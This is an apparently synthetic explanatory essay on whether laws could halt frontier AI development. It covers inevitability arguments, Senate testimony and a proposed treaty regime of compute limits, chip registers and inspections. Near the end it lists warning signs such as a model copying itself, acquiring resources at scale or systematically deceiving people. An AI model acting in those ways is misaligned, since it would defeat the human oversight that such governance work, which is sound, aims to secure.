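# Can the development of powerful AI be stopped by law, and would public belief make such a law enforceable?

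## What does it mean to say that AI cannot be regulated?

Regulating artificial intelligence (AI) means using laws, standards and international agreements to govern how companies build AI systems and how people use them. Some of this is already routine. The European Union, for example, has had an AI Act since 2024. A more drastic proposal is for governments to slow, halt or forbid the development of more powerful AI because people might lose control of it. Campaigners have pressed for this for years, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported recent bills to do so in the United States and the United Kingdom.

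A common view is that no law could stop the development of powerful AI, because rivals would build it anyway, nobody can police software, and technological progress cannot be stopped. People who favour controls answer that these objections apply to a world in which few people take the danger seriously, and that controls would pass and hold if enough people did. Both positions are hard to test as stated, because "regulating AI" covers at least three activities, and people who call it impossible may mean any of four things.

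### How companies make and run a model

An AI model of the kind in dispute is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to what a user types. Training is the computation that sets these weights. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, describes two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model works through a huge body of text, and training adjusts its weights step by step so that it captures the patterns in the text more closely. In the second, reinforcement learning, the developer sets tasks and rewards good results, and the model learns to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant.

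Running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question, is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, which means the amount of calculation and, loosely, the specialised chips that perform it. Developers keep finding better methods that lower the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Because of this algorithmic progress, as it is known, a stock of chips too small for a dangerous model one year may be large enough some years later.

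Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general systems of its time, takes a great many chips in large data centres, but copying its weights afterwards takes seconds. A government that wants to keep some ability out of the world therefore has to act before or during training, or else guard the weights very well. The line between training and inference, which means running a trained model, has also begun to blur. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of that year, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. If he is right, companies now develop new models partly by running existing ones.

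Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every intellectual task. Most proposed bans target this kind of AI and leave alone the systems people already use. In American documents, the word has recently acquired a second meaning. President Trump has told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). An American official who praises "super intelligence" may therefore be referring to existing AI, such as a chatbot.

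### Three things that "regulating AI" can mean

Use regulation consists of rules on how people apply or sell existing AI systems within a country, for example in hiring, lending, medical diagnosis, policing or driverless cars. A sceptic, Koonin (2026), makes the clearest case for treating it separately. In *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, he accepts that such rules are feasible and already under way. He disputes that governments can also regulate the making of more capable systems, which happens worldwide and relies on published knowledge and chips that are on sale. He complains that people who speak of "regulating AI" as one project use the feasibility of the first task to make the second look feasible too.

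AI Myths' *We can't regulate AI* treats the phrase as a misconception because existing laws already apply to AI, including Europe's data protection regulation and the American law on health records. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a hospital's software is outside the law, but it has no bearing on whether anyone could stop a company from training a stronger model.

Transparency duties on frontier developers need a separate category because they apply to the companies that build the most capable models but don't limit what those companies may build. A company that trains a dangerous model and reports it accurately has complied with a pure transparency rule. California's transparency law for frontier developers has been in force since 2026. Koonin wants more such duties, with laboratories keeping detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and opening them to a designated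 government body. He prefers this to approval before release, which he says "implies the ability to stop something".

The third activity, development control, is the one in real dispute. It covers every rule that limits or forbids making more capable AI, and the proposals vary widely in severity. A ban has no built-in end. For example, a US Senate bill would outlaw superintelligence permanently and set up a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A moratorium halts development until stated conditions are met. "Pacing" is milder still. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability appears in a given jurisdiction. Amodei, who wants pacing, says explicitly that it does not mean halting training.

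Some controls on AI development would barely affect ordinary users. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute, let an auditor check the figures, and then move compute away from research on new capabilities. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute spent on such research from 64 to 19 per cent and raises the share spent on serving customers from 19 to 51 per cent. The company would develop new models more slowly but run more inference.

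Still, regulating either the use or the development of AI can affect the other. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that heavy rules on use deter customers from adopting AI, which reduces the reward for developing it, so a law aimed at use can seriously hinder development. Whoever bans the training of new models must also make sure that chips now serving customers are not secretly used for training, and what customers may keep using depends on how good those checks are.

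### Four meanings of "cannot"

Sometimes the claim means that the technology will come whatever anyone does. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, disagrees: "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." In his view, regulation shapes market incentives, and so which technologies are profitable. The relevant historical evidence is whether people have ever left a useful and buildable technology unbuilt, and for how long. The claim also depends on whose actions are meant. Koonin says capable AI is coming regardless of what any single jurisdiction does, which could be true even if all the main jurisdictions could prevent it by acting together.

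A different claim is that nobody could detect a breach. Koonin says an outsider could not tell the training of a model with 70 billion weights on rented computers from the running of a weather forecast. This is a problem of verification, which means checking that another party is keeping to an agreement. History is of little help with it, but engineers can settle much of it by measuring observable signs of what chips and data centres are doing.

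Or the speaker may mean that states would not keep to a limit even if everyone could see who broke it. Koonin's example is climate agreements. Governments signed them, and then some withdrew or quietly revised their targets while emissions kept rising. Everyone could see the rise, but governments were unwilling to make the sacrifices that compliance required. Whether AI would go the same way depends on what each state expects to gain by defection, that is, by breaking or refusing an agreement while others keep to it. Better sensors would help only if they changed that expectation.

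Finally, "cannot" may mean that no government would pass such a law. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked their prime minister to back a ban on superintelligence, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The same month, technology executives gathered at the White House on terms that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The relevant evidence is political (votes, polls and party platforms), and it can go out of date faster than the other three kinds because an election or a disaster can overturn it within months.

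People often assert several of these at once. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI research done by AI. They wrote that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is a point about defection. They also wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools "today", but they want someone to build them, so they are saying only that it cannot be done yet.

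The claim that AI cannot be regulated is also sometimes mixed with the claim that it should not be. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. The last two are reasons not to want a halt. Only the first bears on whether a halt is feasible, and it would need a further argument that authoritarian states could not be brought into one. The essay also proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help, so he clearly thinks law can control some AI development.

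Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* offers another version, that "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." This is a weak claim about law, because a legislature can ban something before anyone has made it, provided it can describe the thing well enough. The article's underlying objection is that the danger is science fiction. That objection concerns whether a ban is needed, and its strength doesn't depend on how easy the ban would be to enforce.

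### Enforcement comes in degrees

A rule is enforceable to the extent that the authorities are likely to detect a breach and punish it heavily enough to deter others, using only the resources they are willing to commit. No rule is perfectly enforceable. Every country enforces laws against theft, and theft continues, but few people conclude that these laws have failed, because they keep theft down to a level that a society can live with.

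Koonin accepts this standard for other technologies. Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors for a time, yet he says of the inspection system that "it is not nothing". He argues against a comprehensive AI treaty on the grounds that AI would be much harder to regulate than nuclear technology.

A heavy penalty can only partly make up for weak detection. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, reported that the Senate ban, then still in draft, carried 20-year prison sentences for people working on superintelligence. A developer who is confident of not being caught has little reason to care how long the sentence is.

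How strict enforcement must be depends on how much harm a single breach could do. Suppose 20 groups each try once to train a forbidden model, and inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one group succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If the inspectors' success rate were 99 per cent, that chance would still be about 18 per cent. Stopping 90 per cent of attempts would be an excellent record for police dealing with burglary, but it would be close to useless against superintelligence if a single one could kill everybody.

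A law that doesn't fully stop the development of powerful AI can still succeed if its aim is delay. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Larsen and Dean estimate that their scheme, which would limit capabilities research to 15 per cent of compute from January 2027, would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough by itself, and would use it to put something more durable in place. Whether a law counts as enforceable therefore depends partly on whether it is meant to delay powerful AI or prevent it permanently.

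### The claim about belief

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the best-known opponents of the view that nobody can stop AI. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. On the book's website, in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they point out that governments hold back all sorts of technologies, and conclude that the obstacle with AI "is that people don't understand the threat." Their general position is that controls on AI development would become enforceable if enough people believed the danger was real.

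Someone may accept that limits on AI would hold if the right people were convinced of the danger, and still expect no controls because that belief will not spread, or will spread too late. The present lack of controls does not refute the claim, since a conditional can be true while its condition is unmet. A case in which the right people were convinced of a danger and a limit still failed would count against it. Polls that record growing alarm help show whether the condition is close to being met, but they do not confirm the claim.

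The phrase "enough people" doesn't specify which people. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would give the decision to ordinary people through a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Yudkowsky and Soares focus on leaders. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they imagine the heads of six powers, including the United States, China and Russia, each convinced that their own survival depends on nobody building superintelligence. They argue that even a leader who disagreed would not want to defy that coalition. Smith thinks that sceptics at home and China both still need to be frightened. These are separate conditions, because alarm among the American public would not by itself convince Chinese officials.

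What each party knows about the others may also matter. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the employees' statement because it helps to establish common knowledge, meaning that people believe something, know that others believe it, and know that the others know this. A company that privately wants to slow down has little reason to do so if it thinks its competitors don't want to.

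It also matters what people believe about the danger. Smith describes two researchers who spoke out in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, of Anthropic, agreed with him that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade, but said he believed the company was trying its best. Amodei also thinks the risks are serious, and he concludes that democracies should slow down while making sure that authoritarian states do not get there first. People can therefore believe AI is dangerous and still build it, and someone who mainly fears what a rival would do with it may want to build faster. Yudkowsky and Soares need people to accept the narrower claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, including whoever built it, and that nobody would gain by building it first.

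## Is powerful AI bound to be built sooner or later?

People who accept that superintelligence would kill everyone may still see no point in a ban if they think somebody will build it anyway. They may think so because of how technology has developed, because the future is very long, or because the rewards are so large. These arguments support different conclusions about what a law could do.

### Technological determinism

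Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that societies adapt to it more than they direct it. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) applies this view to AI. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream that still reaches the valley floor when people put barriers in its way.

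Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. After more than 10,000 years of separate development, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that inventions appear soon after their prerequisites do, whoever is working on them. They estimate that enough compute to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

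These cases are good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. But people wanted these inventions and nobody was trying to stop them, so we can't learn much from them about what happens when governments jointly forbid the work. Inventions also don't always appear soon after they become possible. Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s and that engineers of his day could probably have made the parts precisely enough, but most of it wasn't built until 1991.

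In discussing bans, Barnett and colleagues say that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do much the same job, and that human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think governments may be able to delay, but cannot forgo, a technology that quickly gives its adopters an overwhelming economic or military advantage. This claim is much narrower than the image of the stream suggests, because it allows for delay and applies only if the adopters gain. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that adopters of superintelligence would gain, though a government that wrongly expected to gain might still build it.

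Scholars of technology mostly reject determinism. The historian G. Pascal Zachary, in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), says specialists think societies shape technology, while nearly every influential American who talks about AI describes it as out of control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize on the Cosmos Institute's blog, calls determinism "more akin to faith than law". Jan Kulveit objects on the forum LessWrong that humanity coordinates badly now but could get better at it, which would make its past record a poor guide.

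However, we can show that people could have chosen differently in the past without learning how to choose differently now. Zachary quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who complained 25 years ago that his colleagues' theories were useful for reconstructing old choices but "distinctly impotent" on present ones.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more careful claim in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture holds that humanity will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", provided that scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease". A possible technology is one that physical laws and material constraints allow. The conjecture does not predict what route technological development will take.

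Bostrom argues that research priorities affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does. If researchers neglect one route, they may reach the same capability by another, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

Superintelligence is probably a possible technology in this sense, so the conjecture predicts that someone will obtain it unless scientific and technological research as a whole stops. A ban confined to AI would let work on chips, mathematics and the brain continue, and each advance could make superintelligence easier to build. Anyone who accepts the conjecture should therefore expect a ban on superintelligence alone to fail eventually.

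But Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continued. A permanent, successful ban on superintelligence would be an example of this, so citing the conjecture as proof that no such ban can last assumes what it is meant to prove. Bostrom's supporting argument, that forbidden work gets easier with time, is a more serious problem for a ban.

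The conjecture also contains no date. It would be just as true if the first superintelligence appeared in 3000 as in 2030, so it is no objection to a 20-year moratorium. Nor does it mean people should give up. Bostrom's later paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers a world in which some level of technological development almost certainly devastates civilisation. Sandberg sees that threat as a good reason for people to act together to stop the conjecture from coming true. Even if they only delayed a dangerous technology, they might have time to develop protective ones first.

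### Competition and profit

The argument from competition is that a company that stopped alone would lose customers, investors and staff to its rivals and change very little. The employees' statement described this pressure. The argument does not depend on a theory of history. According to Quartz, Amodei's essay of January 2026 makes the same argument, saying that the prize is so attractive that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow down. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China, and says their only constraints are financial and physical.

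The argument from competition is the most serious of the three, and it shows that no participant can stop the race alone. If a law bound all of them, a company that stopped would no longer lose its customers to rivals that carried on. A legislature can pass such a law within one country, but there is no legislature above countries, so the argument depends on whether rival states could accept a common limit.

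### Borretti's case against inevitability

In *On Inevitability*, the writer Fernando Borretti (2026) criticizes the idea that powerful AI is inevitable. He first points out that "inevitable" covers the entire future, and that over a long enough period almost anything will happen, including human extinction. He accepts that humans may well not be the dominant intelligence in a million years, but denies that this is a reason to build superintelligence today. He compares the inference to "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?"

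He then proposes a dated version, "n-inevitable", meaning inevitable within n years. If superintelligence is 10-inevitable, for example, it will arrive within ten years whatever governments do. This version is an improvement because it can turn out wrong, but it is also much harder to defend. Rapid progress and heavy spending support a different prediction, that superintelligence will arrive if nobody intervenes.

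Borretti thinks the dated claim is false because so few people can advance the technology. He counts in effect two frontier companies, both in the same city, which must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance the frontier slightly. A small group of researchers moves between the leading laboratories, which adopt the same methods at about the same time. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" he asks. He thinks the spread of nuclear weapons would have looked more inevitable when Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them.

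Sandberg's review of past bans partly supports him. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in small, hidden places, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. Frontier AI now needs highly visible infrastructure, but the incentives to build it are enormous and, as Borretti himself says, China is in the race too. Algorithmic progress may also mean that development doesn't stay concentrated at a few large sites.

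His case is weakest on politics. He writes that the companies have "little political power with which to oppose regulation", but offers no evidence. A month later, their executives and President Trump signed the voluntary pact at the White House. The pact leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties, according to Görgen (2026) in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, had already warned against letting the people who build AI decide how they are governed. Trump may have had his own reasons for opposing regulation, so the pact doesn't prove that lobbying works. Still, the concentration that makes the companies easy to find also gives a few executives great wealth and direct access to the president.

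Borretti's answer to the economic argument has a gap too. He says the profits are no reason to build superintelligence because humans would lose control of it and would not share in the profits. This persuades only people who already accept the danger. An investor who expects to sell shares in two years, or who thinks the danger is exaggerated, still has a reason to pay for the work.

Even if Borretti is right that powerful AI is avoidable, its development could still be very likely, so he has shown less than a campaigner for a ban needs.

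### What senators heard

Industry witnesses at US Senate hearings often expressed the idea that AI is inevitable, and senators took it up, according to Leach (2026) in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. Leach studied six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She grouped passages by theme and found the same pattern for two other ideas, that AI will bring tremendous benefits and that American companies building it serve the national interest.

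William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", since anyone can read the algorithms and send the software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, never called AI inevitable, but Leach thinks he assumed it was. Altman contrasted releasing AI gradually, so that people could get used to it, with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once, and left out the option of not building it.

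The clearest link to policy is a remark by Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair. He said of the pause in AI development that experts had requested, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the situation to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Two witnesses at the same hearing, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months. Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to dismiss slowing AI as unfeasible. Other testimony supported milder rules. For example, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses rather than of the technology itself.

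Leach also sees a contradiction in how industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable and yet so fragile that strict rules would make it stagnate. The claims are consistent if the witnesses meant that AI will be built somewhere in the world but America could lose its lead, which Dally did speak of preserving. On this reading, though, his argument is about rivalry with other countries, and the genie metaphor adds nothing to it.

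A thematic analysis like Leach's can show that people expressed an idea, how they worded it and which proposals they connected it with. Showing how common the idea was would require counting, and Leach gives what she calls representative examples, without frequencies. She set out to look for assumptions that favoured the industry, and she reports no second reader who classified the passages independently. She counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses. The method also cannot show that the testimony changed any senator's mind. Blumenthal, for example, may have doubted a pause simply because he knew how the Senate votes.

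### Can the belief make itself true?

Blumenthal was forecasting a decision that he and his colleagues had some power to make. If enough legislators expect a proposal to fail, they don't spend time on it, and it fails. Zachary opens his article with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences".

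According to *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (2026) by Ben Rhodes, a former adviser to President Obama, the leaders of AI companies say that only the government can slow them down, the government says the market will set the pace, and the market rests on a belief that everything will somehow work out. Companies and government both add that they could not stop anyway because of China. Each therefore has an excuse for leaving the decision to somebody else. Rhodes calls this powerlessness "an illusion" and proposes compulsory safety tests and incident reports or, if the government won't act, a pause agreed among the companies. He doesn't think people can "close Pandora's Box" and undo what already exists.

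Borretti sees a similar effect among people who work on AI safety. If they are certain that superintelligence is coming, they look for ways to make it go well and never consider preventing it. Fewer people then work on prevention, which makes prevention less likely.

Even a mistaken expectation that a technology will be built can help bring it about. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it expected Germany to build one. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and drawing attention to German activity. The letter helped to start the Manhattan Project, which set out to build the bomb before Germany did. As Zachary notes, Germany never mounted a sustained effort.

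A determinist can reply that a belief may be self-fulfilling and still correct. When depositors expect a run on their bank, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Each of them was right to expect the failure, and anyone who had left their money in would have lost it. Similarly, an AI company may be right that its rivals will continue, even if they continue only because they expect the same of it. Telling one company that its belief is self-fulfilling gives it no reason to stop. It still lacks the common knowledge that Schulman hoped the employees' statement would help create.

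The belief could also be correct for reasons unrelated to people holding it. If the profits are large enough, companies will build more powerful AI whether or not they think it is inevitable. Neither Rhodes nor Borretti shows how much of the race comes from expectation and how much from money. Public commitments by enough companies and governments could slow the part that comes from expectation. Slowing the part driven by money would require a law that made forbidden development unprofitable, which it could do only if inspectors could find the people doing it.

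## Could a limit on AI development be policed, and for how long?

Inspectors can catch people who break a ban only if the forbidden work leaves traces. Koonin thinks AI development leaves almost none, which is one of his main reasons for expecting controls to fail. Engineers who disagree point out that training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips, and some of them have worked out how inspectors could count those chips and monitor their use. Such schemes could probably work against AI as companies build it today, but they would get harder to run every year because algorithmic progress keeps reducing the number of chips needed to reach a given level of capability.

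### What inspectors could detect

Koonin ranks technologies by how easily outsiders can detect work on them, and puts nuclear weapons at the easy end. A country that wants a bomb needs large plants, which satellites can see, and highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which somebody has to mine, process and ship. Tests shake the ground and leave particles in the air. The International Atomic Energy Agency can do its job because inspectors can visit the plants and measure the materials.

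Biological weapons are moderately hard to police. A good laboratory and the right expertise may be enough to make them, but there are still some signs of the work. Companies that make DNA to order can check the orders against lists of dangerous sequences. Large trials need many animals or people, and a government that vaccinated its own population before an attack would attract attention.

Koonin ranks AI among the hardest technologies to police. In his view, a data centre that trains a language model differs only in degree from one that handles advertising or financial analysis. Because the methods are public, the chips are on sale and anyone can copy the models, he writes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" for a determined developer, who can work from a bedroom. He adds that AI is weakening the few checks on biological weapons by reducing the expertise needed to make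 them.

He is right about small models and about copies of finished ones. The bedroom is a poor example for frontier training, though, which is what a ban would target. The most detailed reply to him comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. Four of its researchers, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty with a commentary. They measure training in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, and they measure chips against the H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. On their assumptions, one H100 would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which is slightly less than developers used for some near-frontier models of 2025. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*,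 estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train. (He is one of the treaty's four authors, and a different person from the Barnett who writes for Mechanize.)

These chips come from very few companies. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them. Only ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. For now, a small number of factories produce nearly everything an inspector would want to count, but this may change because China is developing its own supply chain.

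Large groups of chips are also hard to hide. An H100 uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can detect the buildings, the waste heat and the power lines. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

Koonin's claim that AI has no observable footprint is therefore too strong. But his argument does hold for what a data centre's chips are computing. Outside observers can't tell that from knowing where the data centre is, so a treaty would have to let inspectors in.

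### How the proposed treaty would work

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that aimed to include every country. They would form an executive council in which each had a veto, and a technical body of specialists would run the daily work. The draft describes its numerical limits as best guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

The first control limits the size of training runs. Members would forbid any run above 10²⁴ operations. Anyone planning a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would have to submit the code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of models that already existed when the treaty began. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ operations by the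 middle of 2025, and many developers had published the weights, so this limit is meant to stop large improvements to existing models, not their continued use.

The second control is on chips. Any linked group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building. Within 120 days, each country would submit a register of these chips' location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but moving any would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval.

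The authors chose 16 because so small a group would take about two years to reach the forbidden level. They would begin with the largest groups, which are both the easiest to find and the quickest to break the limit:

| Computing power, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Target date for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
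| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | never |

This timetable doesn't match the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to register everything above the limit. The longer period is probably more realistic. Sellers' records would help trace chips, but not all of them. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and 10,000 of these in one place could pass the forbidden level in little more than a day.

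New chips are easier to control than old ones. Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Treaty members would normally refuse to sell chips to non-members, which would give those countries a reason to join.

A big data centre could break the limit in hours, so the draft calls for continuous checks rather than a visit every few months. These would include inspectors on site, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gave the declared result. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slower cables would let a company serve its customers while making large-scale training impractical. If the technical body could not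 tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Under the draft's challenge inspections, a country would have to open a suspected secret site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection needs the consent of the whole executive council, which at first means both the United States and China. The procedure is therefore weakest for the two countries most able to build superintelligence, because either could block an inspection of its own territory, though a refusal would look suspicious and the draft anticipates that each would also rely on its own intelligence agencies.

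The last and most controversial control is on research. The draft restricts work on more efficient training of general AI, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. Medical AI, driverless cars and other narrow applications would remain legal. National agencies would keep in touch with researchers in nearby fields, and American and Chinese officials would interview some of them. The authors estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. That is few enough people to keep track of, but about 70,000 attend the leading AI conferences and millions have some relevant training.

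Scher and colleagues believed the plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in late 2025. They also wrote that the political will did not exist, and that later advances in AI could make the plan less effective.

### Which checks already exist

Under the draft, inspectors would choose among many methods of checking what chips do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mainly at the research institute RAND, examines these methods more closely. It separates the task of confirming that declared chips are doing what their owner says from that of confirming that nobody is using undeclared ones. It covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and describes six "layers" of checks that could each provide evidence of compliance.

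Three layers depend on equipment. Security features inside a chip could record traces of what it has run. Devices on the cables could copy the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Sensors could measure how much power a data centre uses, which would show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done there. The remaining layers depend on people, through whistleblowing, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies.

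Only the verification methods that rely on people are close to ready. Whistleblower schemes and interviews have precedents and need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues cannot say how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff. Chips already contain some of the security features, because customers want protection from hackers, but nobody has yet made these features reliable enough for rivals to trust. Much of the monitoring equipment that would sit outside the chips did not exist when Baker and colleagues' paper appeared in July 2025. A year later, Barnett wrote that monitoring methods still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations. Scher and colleagues expect that it will take two to five years to develop on-chip methods that could resist a competent state, and they see no substitute for people on site until then.

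States could try to evade any of these checks, and Baker and colleagues expect the equipment-based ones to be beatable until research advances substantially. But they found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report (Harack, 2025), also describes workable approaches and argues that spending on them now would make later agreements cheaper and safer to sign. Harack is more doubtful about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, but a limit on frontier training would not need such rules.

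Using several layers together would help a great deal if they failed independently. If the same 20 groups each try once to train a forbidden model, one layer that stops 90 per cent of attempts leaves an 88 per cent chance that at least one group succeeds. A second layer, equally good and independent, reduces that chance to 18 per cent, and a third reduces it to 2 per cent. Real layers would be less independent. Whistleblowing and interviews, for example, both depend on somebody inside the project being willing to talk or unable to lie convincingly, so a project that defeated one would have a good chance of defeating the other.

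Companies could begin testing some verification methods without a treaty. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations the kind of access its own risk assessors have. They would check its safety practices and monitor, among other things, how it divides its compute. This would show whether outsiders can follow a frontier company's work from within. International verification would be much harder, because a government with a secret project would be trying to mislead inspectors, whereas Anthropic is inviting the evaluators in.

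Equipment that lets inspectors see what a chip is doing could also expose trade secrets or military data, and a body that could switch off other people's chips would hold great power. Baker and colleagues suggest exempting small computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

### What exactly would the law forbid?

An inspector also needs to know what counts as a breach, and nobody can measure superintelligence directly. A lawyer writing on LessWrong, in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, criticises proposals that define the forbidden system by its possible result, such as human extinction, arguing that such a rule could take effect only after the disaster. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks.)

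A law can apply before anyone is hurt, as laws against reckless driving do, but the danger from an AI model would be difficult to prove. A prosecutor would have to show that a particular model could kill everybody, and the company would find experts to say that it could not.

The lawyer would prefer precise thresholds for warning signs, much as nuclear inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity. Possible signs include a model's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically. If specialists don't define such thresholds, the lawyer expects legislators to limit compute instead, and company lawyers to find ways to stay just within that limit, as multinationals do with tax. Fines would not stop this if companies could treat them as a business expense.

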